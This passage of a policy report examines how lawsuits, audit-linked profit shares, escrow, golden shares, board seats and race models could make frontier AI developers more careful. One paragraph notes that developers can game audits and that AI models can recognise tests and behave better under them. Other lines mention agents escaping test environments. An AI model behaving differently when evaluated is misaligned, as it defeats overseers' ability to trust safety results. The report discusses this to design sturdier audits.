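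| California v. OpenAI | Penalties and the cost of abatement | Contain and test its agents to a standard a court sets |
| Public Citizen v. five developers | Future products | Stop developing the most advanced models |

The Bartz case has produced the largest publicly known sum, though it has probably changed what developers build less than any other case. Plaintiffs in the suits that could change the most are seeking the least money and face the hardest legal questions.

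### The tobacco settlement

American states have had a very large settlement with cigarette makers for 28 years. In 1994 Mississippi sued the companies to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers, and other states followed. Four states settled separately in 1997 and 1998. On November 23, 1998, the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest companies, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard.

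The companies promised about $206 billion over 25 years, and the payments continue indefinitely after that. The yearly sum depends on how many cigarettes the companies ship in the United States compared with 1997. If shipments are 10 percent below the 1997 level, the payment is 9.8 percent lower, before an inflation increase of at least 3 percent a year. In return, the states gave up their past and future claims for health costs, but individual smokers kept the right to sue.

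The economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer pointed out in 1998, about an earlier version of the tobacco settlement, that a payment tied to sales works like a tax. Every large company owed roughly the same amount per pack, so all of them could raise prices together, and smokers paid for most of the settlement. On the day of the signing, the two largest companies added 45 cents to the wholesale price of a pack that sold for a little over $2 in shops.

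The higher prices cost smokers money but were good for their health. Studies generally find that a 10 percent rise in cigarette prices reduces smoking by about 4 percent, so an increase of about a fifth should have cut it by about 8 percent. Cigarette sales actually fell by about 10 percent in 1999. Frank Sloan and Justin Trogdon estimated in 2004 that the settlement had reduced smoking among people aged 18 to 20 by about 13 percent by 2002, with smaller reductions among most other adults.

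The agreement also banned cartoon characters, billboards, ads on buses and trains, and clothing with brand names. The companies had to close their joint research council, which had spread doubt about the dangers of smoking, and publish millions of internal documents. The money also paid for a foundation whose "truth" campaign warned teenagers about the industry. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues credited the campaign with about 22 percent of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002.

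The companies found other ways to sell, more than doubling their spending on advertising and promotion from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003. Most of the increase went on discounts that partly offset the price rise. In 2002 a California judge fined R.J. Reynolds $20 million for magazine advertising that reached teenagers, and the company appealed and later settled for a little less. Attorneys general could enforce the advertising limits because advertisements are public, but a restriction on how a developer trains its models would be much harder to check from outside.

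Small manufacturers that had not signed could undercut the ones that had. The agreement let the signers reduce their payments if they lost market share, unless a state made non-signers set aside a similar sum for each cigarette. The settling states passed such laws, so the settlement came to protect the companies it was meant to punish. A settlement with only the largest AI developers might need a similar rule, which could burden newcomers.

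#### How the states came to depend on the money

The agreement did not require the states to spend the payments on health. The Government Accountability Office found that between 2000 and 2005 the states put about 30 percent into health care, 23 percent into filling budget gaps and 3.5 percent into reducing smoking.

Many states sold bonds to be repaid from future tobacco payments, which gave them cash at once and moved the risk of falling sales to investors. ProPublica reported in 2014 that several state and local governments had raised about $3 billion by promising to repay $64 billion decades later. When sales fell faster than forecast, some governments had to choose between adding their own money and letting the bonds default.

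In March 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond to guarantee that the plaintiffs would be paid if they won again. Philip Morris said the bond could bankrupt it and that it might miss a payment of about $2.5 billion due to the states in April. More than thirty attorneys general, whose offices had sued the industry a few years earlier, asked the court to lower the bond. The court did, and in 2005 the Illinois Supreme Court threw out the verdict.

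Florida's legislature also capped appeal bonds at $100 million in 2000, shortly before a Miami jury awarded smokers $145 billion, and most other states eventually passed caps. The attorneys general had a respectable argument that a company should be able to appeal without going bankrupt first, but they were defending their own states' income against smokers who had won in court.

This dependence had limits. The same states protected the companies when bankruptcy threatened the settlement payments, but they did not protect cigarette sales. They raised their average cigarette tax from about 40 cents a pack in 1998 to almost $2 by 2024. Every increase reduced the payments, but the higher taxes brought in more than the states lost.

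### When a lawsuit deters

An award deters a company that cares about money if it exceeds the gain from the wrong divided by the chance of having to pay. Suppose piracy saves the example company $10 million on books and gets its model to market two months sooner, which adds $2 billion in profit. If the company were sure to pay $1.5 billion, it would still be $510 million better off than by obeying the law. If it thought it had an even chance of not having to pay, the award would have to exceed $4.02 billion to deter it.

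Disgorgement is meant to match the company's gain, but it also fails to deter a company that can hope to escape liability, unless a court adds a penalty. Delay weakens deterrence further. Anthropic downloaded its first pirated library in June 2021, and payments to the authors began in November 2026, when the company was worth about a thousand times the settlement. A young developer in a hurry can reasonably expect that, by the time it has to pay, it will either be a much larger company or have failed and pay nothing.

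Litigation works best when obeying the law is easy and inexpensive. A developer that can buy a book for $20 has little reason to risk paying $3,150, unless buying it also causes delay. Where the lawful route is slow or expensive, as careful safety testing can be, a company may decide to pay the occasional settlement instead. An injunction is stronger then, because a company that defies one faces contempt of court and can't simply budget for the penalty.

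A settlement becomes an ordinary cost of business when the company can predict it and pass it on to customers. Tobacco companies could do both with their settlement payments, which still did a lot of good because each cigarette caused harm and higher prices led people to smoke fewer. Most of the danger from frontier AI does not come from each use. A fee on every token would reduce harmless uses along with harmful ones, and would not specifically address the risk of an agent escaping from a test.

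Whether the winners become dependent on the developer's success depends mainly on how they are paid. The authors in Bartz receive a fixed sum, so once Anthropic has paid, its later fortunes don't affect them, and they remain free to sue it again. The record companies now earn more if the generators they sued do well, much as the states that settled with tobacco companies did. A government that wins a continuing payment can reduce its exposure by saving the money. Oklahoma's voters amended the state constitution in 2000 to put a growing part of its tobacco payments, eventually three quarters, into a trust that can spend only its investment earnings.

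## Attaching conditions on the developer's conduct

A court can make a developer pay only after the developer has done something wrong, but a contract or a law can set terms in advance. Those terms can tie the amount a developer owes to how it behaves, or let the holder of the claim block a decision or inspect the company's records.

### A lower rate for passing an audit

Suppose outsiders are entitled to 10 percent of the example company's profit, but only 5 percent in any year when its new model passes an outside safety audit before release. If the audit caused no delay, passing it would save the company $2 billion in the ordinary year and $75 billion in the windfall year.

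Suppose the audit and the resulting repairs delay the release by three months. The delay might cost a tenth of the year's profit if customers keep paying for the older models, but it could cost the whole quarter's profit if they don't.

| What the company keeps | Ordinary year | Windfall year |
|---|---|---|
| No audit, 10% rate | $36 billion | $1,350 billion |
| Audit passed, no delay | $38 billion | $1,425 billion |
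| Audit passed, delay costs a tenth of profit | $34.2 billion | $1,282.5 billion |
| Audit passed, delay costs a quarter of profit | $28.5 billion | $1,068.75 billion |

With either delay, the company does better by skipping the audit and paying 10 percent. In the milder case, doing the audit would cost it $4 billion of profit in the ordinary year and save it only $2.2 billion on the claim.

Delaying for an audit pays only if the gap between the unaudited and audited rates is more than 95 percent of the share of profit that the delay costs, because a company that passes keeps 95 percent of its profit. If the delay costs a tenth of the profit, the gap has to exceed 9.5 points, so the unaudited rate has to exceed 14.5 percent. If it costs a quarter, the unaudited rate has to exceed 28.75 percent. A gap of 5 points makes up for a delay that costs up to 5.3 percent of the year's profit, or about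 19 days' worth.

These thresholds are the same in both years because the cost of lost time grows with profit. An auditor's fee doesn't grow with profit, so a $1 billion test takes 2.5 percent of the company's profit in the ordinary year and less than a tenth of a percent in the windfall year. A discount can therefore persuade a very profitable developer to spend money on safety much more easily than to wait.

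In the loss-making year the company owes nothing at either rate, so it gets no reward for the audit. With a royalty on revenue, cutting the rate from 2 percent to 1 percent in return for the audit would still save it $2 billion.

A single pass mark also has little effect on a company that is certain to pass or certain to fail. Since 1993, American banks' deposit insurance premiums have depended partly on their risk, but from 1996 to 2006 more than nine in ten banks qualified for the best category and paid nothing. A sliding scale would give a developer some reason to improve wherever it started.

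### Holding money until nothing goes wrong

Escrow is money that a neutral party holds until the depositor has met agreed conditions. The example company might deposit 5 percent of each year's profit and get it back, with interest, after three years without a serious accident. Because repayment depends on results rather than on an audit of the company's precautions, nobody has to agree in advance on what a good safety test looks like.

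Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of losing the deposit from 4 percent to 2 percent. That would be worth $40 million to the company in the ordinary year, when the deposit is $2 billion, and $1.5 billion in the windfall year, when the deposit is $75 billion. If the precaution were a test costing $1 billion, the deposit alone would justify paying for it only in the windfall year.

American coal mines have worked under a similar rule since 1977. An operator posts a bond before digging and gets the money back years later, after restoring the land. Many states let large companies promise the money without depositing it, and three of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with restoration work still to do. A promise from a young developer would be no safer, so an escrow for AI should hold cash.

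An escrow can also encourage a company to hide accidents. Some employers pay bonuses to crews that have no injuries, and the Government Accountability Office warned in 2012 that such schemes may discourage workers from reporting injuries. Under an escrow contract, the company could forfeit a small part of the deposit for an accident it reports promptly and all of it for one it conceals. A deposit adds little deterrence against a catastrophe that would destroy the company anyway.

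### What sustainability-linked bonds have done

Sustainability-linked bonds already work much like the example contract. The issuer usually promises to pay a higher interest rate if it misses a target, most often for carbon emissions. The energy company Enel sold the first in 2019, and companies issued $103 billion of them in 2021.

The penalties are small. Godemer, an analyst at BloombergNEF, found that the average increase among the largest of these bonds is a quarter of a percentage point. If the example company had $100 billion of such bonds, missing its target would cost it $250 million a year, about 0.6 percent of an ordinary year's profit.

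Some companies may save money overall even if they miss a target and pay the penalty. Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022), in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, describe a comparison of 102 sustainability-linked bonds with ordinary bonds from the same issuers. Investors accepted an interest rate 29.2 basis points lower on average, while the average penalty was 26.6 basis points. Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, object to this kind of comparison because investors accept a lower initial rate in exchange for the chance of receiving the penalty, so part of the apparent saving is payment for that chance.

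Ul Haq and Doumbia also studied how companies limit the effect of penalties. In their sample of 208 bonds, those with a penalty set the target date 57 percent of the way through the bond's life on average, so a company that missed its target would pay the higher rate for less than half of the bond's life. Bonds that offered a lower rate for success set the date at 36 percent on average, which gives the company more time at the lower rate. Bonds with larger penalties tended to have later target dates, as did bonds from companies with high carbon emissions.

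A company can also repay a bond before the penalty begins. According to Godemer, about 70 percent of the bonds allow early repayment. InvestmentNews' *ESG-linked bonds add clauses that let them escape financial penalties* describes an analysis of 111 bonds, a quarter of which issuers could redeem before any penalty applied. Some contracts also let the company adjust its own targets.

Companies have nonetheless missed targets and paid. The Swiss power producer Axpo fell short of its renewable energy goals by 34 percent, according to IPE, a magazine for pension investors. Greece's Public Power Corporation and the Polish refiner PKN Orlen also missed theirs. GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets. Good* takes this as proof that the targets were not all easy, but a penalty of this size also did not make these companies meet them.

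The best evidence for the bonds comes from Berrada and colleagues, who compared issuers with similar companies before and after the bonds came out. Issuers cut their carbon emissions relative to their size about 7 percentage points a year faster afterwards, when the average cut was about 6 percent. In their model, a bond changes behaviour only if the penalty is large enough relative to the cost of meeting the target, and they think the average issuer's penalty is.

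That is a large effect for such a small penalty. The companies most willing to issue these bonds may already have been planning to cut emissions, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule this out. The payment may also matter less than the public failure. An investor quoted in Sustainable Investor's *Missed targets show a debt market in transition* says the real deterrent is that a company that misses its targets will pay more to borrow later. If so, a developer's failed audit should be public, because the reaction of customers and lenders may hurt the developer more than the higher rate does.

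### Vetoes and the US Steel golden share

In 2025, the White House approved the $14.1 billion purchase of US Steel by Japan's Nippon Steel on condition that the government received a golden share (Paoli 2025, Fortune). The president can stop US Steel from changing its name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or leaving the country. He can also stop it from closing, idling or selling plants until 2035, or until 2027 for the Granite City works in Illinois, according to Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025). The government can appoint a director, and US Steel needs its consent to move production abroad or make large purchases of competitors (Weil's *Presidential action regarding Nippon Steel establishes two new significant CFIUS precedents*).

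The government used this power about three months after the sale. US Steel had told its Granite City workers that the plant would close in November 2025 but that it would keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned the chief executive that the administration would not allow the closure. On September 19 the company reversed its decision and said it would supply the plant with steel slabs "indefinitely" (AIST's *Trump Uses 'Golden Share' to Halt U.S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025)).

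This worked much faster than any bond penalty has, and the government needed no claim on profits. But it worked partly because the agreement named the plant and everyone could see whether it was running. A veto over releasing a model without an audit, or over moving the company abroad, would be about as easy to enforce. A veto over training a more dangerous model would be harder to enforce, because training happens inside a data centre.

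The president also chose which closure to fight. Trump holds the share himself, and in a letter published in the Federal Register in November 2025 he named a Commerce Department official to use the share's powers on his behalf. The Treasury and Commerce Departments will take over when he leaves office. Elected politicians can use this kind of control to protect jobs in a swing state as readily as to protect the public from a dangerous product, and having it makes them answerable for the company. Noah (2026) argued in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections* that the share had put Trump in a bind.

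A European government would have less freedom to use golden shares, because the European Union's highest court has struck down several of them as unjustified restrictions on the free movement of capital.

### Board seats and the ExxonMobil vote

The rest of a board can outvote one or two dissenting directors. In May 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil's shares, proposed four directors to change the oil company's response to climate change. Three won seats over management's opposition (Van Wert, *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil*, 2021). Exxon had already appointed three new directors to deflect the challenge, according to *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021).

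Engine No. 1 won because much larger shareholders agreed with it. BlackRock and Vanguard, which together owned about 14 percent of Exxon, backed some of its candidates (ThinkAdvisor, *BlackRock and Vanguard Played Key Roles in Exxon's Shareholder Proxy Vote*, 2021). Engine No. 1 had told them that Exxon's weak climate strategy put the value of their shares at risk.

Exxon's later conduct shows the limits of that argument. In January 2022 it announced an ambition to reach net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which leaves out the fuel its customers burn. Oil prices then rose, and in October 2023 Exxon agreed to buy Pioneer, a shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. Three months later, with all three of the new directors still on the board, it sued two investor groups to keep a climate proposal off its ballot. Sustainable Investor's *Exxon Exits* quotes a portfolio manager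 at California's teachers' pension fund who called the 2021 meeting "the perfect storm", which suggests that investors could not repeat it at will.

Results from broader studies of shareholder pressure are also mixed. Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied 2,152 private requests that one large investor made to American companies between 1999 and 2009 on environmental, social and governance matters. About 18 percent succeeded, and share prices rose after the successes. Davidson Heath and colleagues found that socially responsible funds mostly invested in companies that already behaved well and did not significantly change those companies' behavior.

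Shareholders can evidently restrain a company when restraint looks profitable, but delaying for safety often won't look profitable. Under the Sanders bill, the public's directors could legally put safety ahead of profit, which the Exxon directors were not elected to do.

### The right to know

All of these devices depend on outsiders finding out what the developer did. Delaware lets shareholders inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, but since 2025 it has limited most requests to formal documents such as board minutes. These would rarely include raw safety results, so a contract should specify what the developer must disclose to the holder. Useful terms would require the results of every pre-release test, including failed ones; notice of accidents within days; and notice before the developer transfers a powerful model to anyone else.

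Such rights place little burden on a developer unless they expose its trade secrets, which it can protect by reporting to an auditor bound to confidentiality. However, they can restrict the holder. If a public fund learned in confidence that a listed developer had failed an audit, the fund could not legally sell its shares in the developer until the news was public.

### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share, called Class T, which elects a majority of the board but has no economic rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the company's filing for its stock market listing, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. They are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the security specialist Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with a fifth seat vacant (Lichtenberg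 (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trustees appoint their own successors and can renew their one-year terms indefinitely.

Trustees have no financial stake in whether a risky model sells well or is delayed, so they don't face the temptation that states faced with their tobacco payments. OpenAI's Foundation is in a different position because it has both the power to choose directors and a 26 percent stake in the company.

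The Trust's power is indirect, however. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the filing denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy, so they work mainly through their choice of directors. The company also has to warn the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That gives the directors the Trust chose time to object. Outsiders can't easily tell whether those directors have ever objected, since board votes are private.

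Seven co-founders hold another special share, with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. It elects the other three of the seven directors (Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Each founder also has a financial interest in the company through about 240 million ordinary shares, worth some $21 billion at the closing price on November 20, though each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity.

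Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest outside investors, are in the opposite position to the Trust because their shares, 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company, bring profits but ordinarily no votes. The company's Public Benefit Fund holds the same class of shares.

### Who grades the developer, and who gains from the grade

If a developer's rate depends on its conduct, the grade for that conduct must be accurate. A developer might train its model on the auditor's questions, submit a version with stricter safeguards than the one it sells, or call a new model an update to avoid an audit. AI models can also recognise some tests and behave better in them than in ordinary use. Auditors can make the grade harder to distort by changing the questions and retesting the model, unannounced, after its release.

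Who pays the auditor matters as much as the test. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that checked their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 on an experiment with 473 plants there. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to about half the plants, paid the auditors from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited then polluted less. A windfall-sharing contract could copy this by paying the auditor out of the claim and letting someone other than the developer choose the firm.

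Whoever receives the money should not also judge whether the company has met the conditions. Under the example contract, the public receives $150 billion in the windfall year if the company skips the audit and $67.5 billion if it passes after the milder delay, a difference of about $241 per US resident. A fund that received the money and also chose the auditor would gain from a failing grade. One solution is to pay the public 5 percent whatever the result and send anything above that to a body with no part in the decision, such as a fund for accident victims.

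### Regulation and liability

A legislature could forbid the example company to release a model before it passes the audit. The rule would apply even in the loss-making year, when a lower profit share is worth nothing, and the public would not have to give up income to reward the company. It would also bind developers that refused to sign a contract. Legislators can also require disclosure or a government veto without taking a share of profits.

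A discount leaves the developer free to pay and go ahead. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that putting a price on conduct works well if slightly worse conduct does only slightly more harm, as with one extra ton of carbon, but that a fixed limit is safer if harm rises sharply past some point. Releasing a model that can break out of its test environment looks more like the second case. A discount suits improvements on a safe minimum, such as more thorough testing than the law requires.

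Liability ties the payment to the harm, which a share of profits can't do. In the earlier example, a failure would cost strangers $50 billion that they couldn't recover. If the law let them recover it, a test that cut the chance of failure by 2 percentage points would be worth $1 billion to the company in any year, more than the escrow offers in an ordinary year. Liability is weaker when victims can't prove what caused their losses, or when the damage exceeds what the company owns. An escrow helps a little when the company owns too little, because the cash is already set aside, but compulsory insurance could cover more.

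A contract can set stricter terms than any government has passed, but a developer may refuse to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will accept evaluators embedded in its offices, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

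## Calculating how a shared prize changes a race

Several researchers have built mathematical models of races in which each developer will slow down only if its rivals do. Researchers can use these models to calculate whether sharing the prize would make developers more careful. The answer depends on the size of the share, who receives it and how much the losers have left.

### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several firms competing to build the first powerful AI. Each firm has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that ruins everyone, however careful the losers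 were.

A firm gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the firm gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how bad a rival's victory is for the firm on a scale from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as disaster). With an enmity of 0.5, a rival's safe win is worth half as much to the firm as its own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses almost the same scale, under the name "winner's advantage".

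Suppose the firms know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.1 ahead and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, its rival could overtake it by choosing just under 0.5. Winning would then be worth almost 0.5 to the rival and losing only 0.3, so the rival would overtake. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, where the rival no longer gains by overtaking. The rival would have to go down to 0.1 to win, and winning at 0.1 is worth no more to it than losing to a leader at 0.2.

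In general, if the leader's safety is s, its lead is Δ and enmity is e, overtaking stops paying when

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e

The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A firm 0.1 ahead has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster, while a firm 0.5 ahead can be completely safe.

To get an average risk, Armstrong and colleagues let each firm's capability fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ with equal probability. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. For n firms, with μ at least as large as e, the risk of disaster is

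1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ)

With two firms, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 22.9 percent. In 56 percent of such races the lead is at least 0.5 and there is no risk. Slightly more than half of the rest end in disaster. Each firm wins half the time, so its expected payoff is the 77.1 percent chance of safety times the average of 1 for winning and 0.5 for losing, or 0.578.

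The risk also depends on what the firms know. Under the same paper's formulas, firms that knew only their own capability would face a risk of about 19 percent in this example, and firms that knew nobody's capability, including their own, would choose complete safety. Nobody has measured the enmity between real developers, so the percentages are useful mainly for comparing versions of the race.

### Adding a windfall clause

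*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to donate a share, τ, of the prize if it wins. Donation enmity, d, measures how little firms value money given to the chosen cause. At d = 0 they value a donated dollar as much as a dollar of profit, and at d = 1 the donation is worth nothing to them.

A safe winner keeps 1 − τ of the prize and values the donation at τ(1 − d), so the clause multiplies the value of profits by 1 − τd. A loser values the share the winner keeps at (1 − τ)(1 − e) and the donation at the same τ(1 − d).

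The donation is worth the same to both firms, so it cancels out of the difference between winning and losing, which falls from e to (1 − τ)e. A firm deciding whether to overtake compares this difference with the value of winning. The clause therefore multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

Suppose the two firms in the example pledge half the prize and their donation enmity is 0.2. Winning safely is now worth 0.9, and losing safely is worth 0.65 instead of 0.5. The firms' enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.278. A leader 0.1 ahead can raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.36, and a lead of 0.278 is enough for complete safety.

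The risk of disaster falls to 13.2 percent, and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.578 to 0.672. The firms are better off after promising away half the prize because the lower risk of disaster is worth more to them than the money.

A small pledge would lower the risk much less. Under the illustrative brackets O'Keefe's group drafted in 2020, the example company would give away 4.7 percent of its profit in the windfall year. With the same donation enmity, that pledge would lower the risk only from 22.9 to 22.1 percent.

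The calculation also assumes that firms can share everything they are racing for. If half the prize were power or prestige, which a firm can't donate, a pledge of half the money would cover only a quarter of the prize, and the risk would fall to about 18 percent.

### When firms would sign

If firms pledge the whole prize before they know who will lead, nobody gains by overtaking, so the winner is completely safe and each firm gets 1 − d, where d is donation enmity. That is better than 0.578 as long as d is below about 0.42, so firms that value the cause at least about 58 percent as much as their own profits would agree to give everything away.

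Bova and colleagues find that firms accept less attractive causes as the race becomes more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the formulas give a 45 percent risk of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.33, so the limit rises to 0.67. These firms would pledge the whole prize to a cause they liked less than a rival's victory. The comparison doesn't depend on how likely the windfall is, because signing has costs and benefits only if the windfall happens.

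Firms that already know their positions have different reasons to sign. Without a pledge, a leader 0.25 ahead would choose a safety of 0.5 and have an expected payoff of 0.5. If both firms pledged 56 percent and the donation enmity were 0.2, the leader could be completely safe and its payoff would rise to 0.89. A 56 percent pledge is the smallest that makes the leader completely safe, and it also gives the leader its highest payoff.

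A leader at least 0.5 ahead gains nothing by pledging half the prize. It is already completely safe and expects a payoff of 1, which the pledge would cut to 0.9. A leader slightly less far ahead would also do better without the pledge, because the small improvement in safety wouldn't make up for the donation. In the two-firm example, every leader more than 0.45 ahead would do better without it, and about 60 percent of races have such a leader.

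This weakens the paper's claim that firms would rarely want to leave the clause once they knew each other's capabilities. The loser would want to keep it, but the leader, which would owe the money, would often want to leave. Letting such a leader leave would do little harm to safety, since it would be at least 90 percent safe anyway, but the intended recipients would lose the money. They would need a contract that the leader couldn't cancel, as in O'Keefe's draft.

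All the firms must sign because each would prefer to stay out while its rivals sign. If a rival pledges half the prize, the value to a firm of losing to that rival rises from 0.5 to 0.65, but if the firm makes the same pledge, the value of winning falls from 1 to 0.9.

Bova and colleagues suggest an assurance contract, under which the winner owes the donation only if every competitor has signed. Each firm then compares a race in which everyone has signed with one in which nobody has, and in the two-firm example it prefers the first. But any firm with a chance of winning can block the contract by refusing to sign.

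### If the firms don't care about the donation

If the firms place no value on the donation, donation enmity is 1. The factor that multiplies enmity is then (1 − τ)/(1 − τ), which equals 1 for any pledge short of the whole prize, so neither enmity nor safety changes. If the firms pledge half the prize, winning is worth 0.5 and losing 0.25, so a firm still does twice as well by winning. The risk of disaster stays at 22.9 percent, and each firm's expected payoff halves.

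The improvement in safety therefore depends on firms caring about the cause. Anthropic's founders, who have pledged most of their wealth, may well care a good deal about what a charity does with the company's money. Ordinary shareholders probably care much less.

But this result relies on the questionable assumption that the loser's payoff shrinks when the winner gives money away. The loser's 0.5 might instead come from its own remaining customers or from living in a world with safe AI, and neither depends on how much profit its rival keeps.

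The next calculation was made here and does not come from Bova and colleagues. It assumes that the firms place no value on the donation and that the loser's payoff stays at 1 − e. Overtaking then stops paying when

(1 − τ)(s − Δ) = (1 − e)s

and enmity falls to (e − τ)/(1 − τ). If the winner gives away a quarter of the prize, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.333 and the risk of disaster to 15.7 percent. If it gives away half, winning is worth no more than losing and the leader can be completely safe.

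| Two firms, maximum capability 2, enmity 0.5 | Value of winning safely | Value of losing safely | New enmity | Disaster risk | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.9% | 0.578 |
| Half the prize to a cause firms value (donation enmity 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.278 | 13.2% | 0.672 |
| Half to a cause firms don't value | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 22.9% | 0.289 |
| A quarter to a cause firms don't value, loser unaffected | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 15.7% | 0.527 |
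| Half to a cause firms don't value, loser unaffected | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0.5 |

In the last two rows the race is safer, but the firms are worse off on average than with no claim. They wouldn't volunteer for the claim before they knew their positions, so a government would have to impose it. Firms that already knew they were in a close race might still agree to it. With a lead of 0.1 and a quarter of the prize at stake, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.225 and the loser's from 0.1 to 0.15.

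A claim with a high trigger takes money from a winner with an enormous profit and nothing from a loser with an ordinary one, as in the last two rows. A public stake of the same size in every developer takes the same fraction of the winner's and the loser's profits, which is closer to the third row. The high trigger is therefore better for slowing a race between firms that don't care where the money goes.

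A newer model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), leads to the same conclusion. Each of three laboratories decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out all three. If they survive, each keeps an ordinary business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership, which is more likely to go to a laboratory that finishes earlier.

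Gan assumes a 75 percent risk of catastrophe when the prize makes up half of the laboratories' combined value. Reducing that share to a quarter lowers the risk to 49 percent. If the value of the laboratories' ordinary businesses stays the same, this means cutting the prize by two thirds.

A claim on two thirds of the prize would have this effect, but a claim on two thirds of the laboratories' entire value would leave the risk at 75 percent, because it would reduce the value of the prize and of their ordinary businesses in the same proportion. Gan does not report this second result, which follows from the payoffs in the model.

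The effect of the prize also depends on how dangerous the race is. When Gan starts from a 75 percent risk, ending the contest for the prize closes 91 percent of the gap between the racing pace and the pace the laboratories would choose together. Starting from 25 percent, it closes 69 percent. Both figures come from ending the contest before making each laboratory count the full danger it creates. They are much lower when the order is reversed.

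### Deciding when to deploy

The models so far concern how carefully firms work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models when firms release what they have built. Two players can each deploy a system worth V. The first to deploy pays a cost I, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the rival receives a share S of its value and the first player keeps the rest. If it is unsafe, both lose D.

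A player deploys once going first is worth more than going second. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out, and a player deploys when V reaches

I/((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the system has an even chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion. If the winner takes everything, a player deploys once the system is worth $200 billion. The expected loss of $500 billion from a catastrophe doesn't deter it, because it expects to lose the same amount if its rival deploys first. The system would have to be worth $1.2 trillion to justify the risk to that player alone, and $2.2 trillion to justify the risk to both.

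If the rivals split the prize equally, the denominator is zero, so neither ever gains by going first. With these numbers, a rival's share of just over 45 percent raises the threshold to $2.2 trillion.

Tan presents a windfall clause as a way to achieve this, but S is the rival's share, while O'Keefe's clause would pay good causes or the world's population. The table compares the two. The public column is this report's own calculation, which assumes that the first player gives a share of the system's value to the public and the rival receives nothing.

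| Share given away | Value at which a player deploys if the rival gets the share | Value at which a player deploys if the public gets it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| 25% | $400 billion | $267 billion |
| 40% | $1 trillion | $333 billion |
| 45% | $2 trillion | $364 billion |
| 50% | Never | $400 billion |

A dollar paid to the rival has twice the effect of a dollar paid to the public, because it makes winning less attractive and losing more attractive. The public's share would have to be about 91 percent to raise the threshold to $2.2 trillion.

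Both columns also assume that the recipient pays none of the $100 billion cost. A rival that owned shares would bear part of it, as would a government that refunded its share of the cost. The threshold would then stay at $200 billion for any public share and for any rival's share below half, so sharing the prize would not change the race. A well-designed profit tax is attractive to investors because it is neutral in the same way.

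The claim that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference is more doubtful, because it assumes that the rival will deploy if the player waits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while watching each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that research.

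Both firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, restraint replaces racing as an equilibrium, because a firm that sees its rival pause can safely pause too. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built. Tan's result therefore applies best to the final moments of a race between players who can't observe or trust each other.

### The stakes rivals already hold

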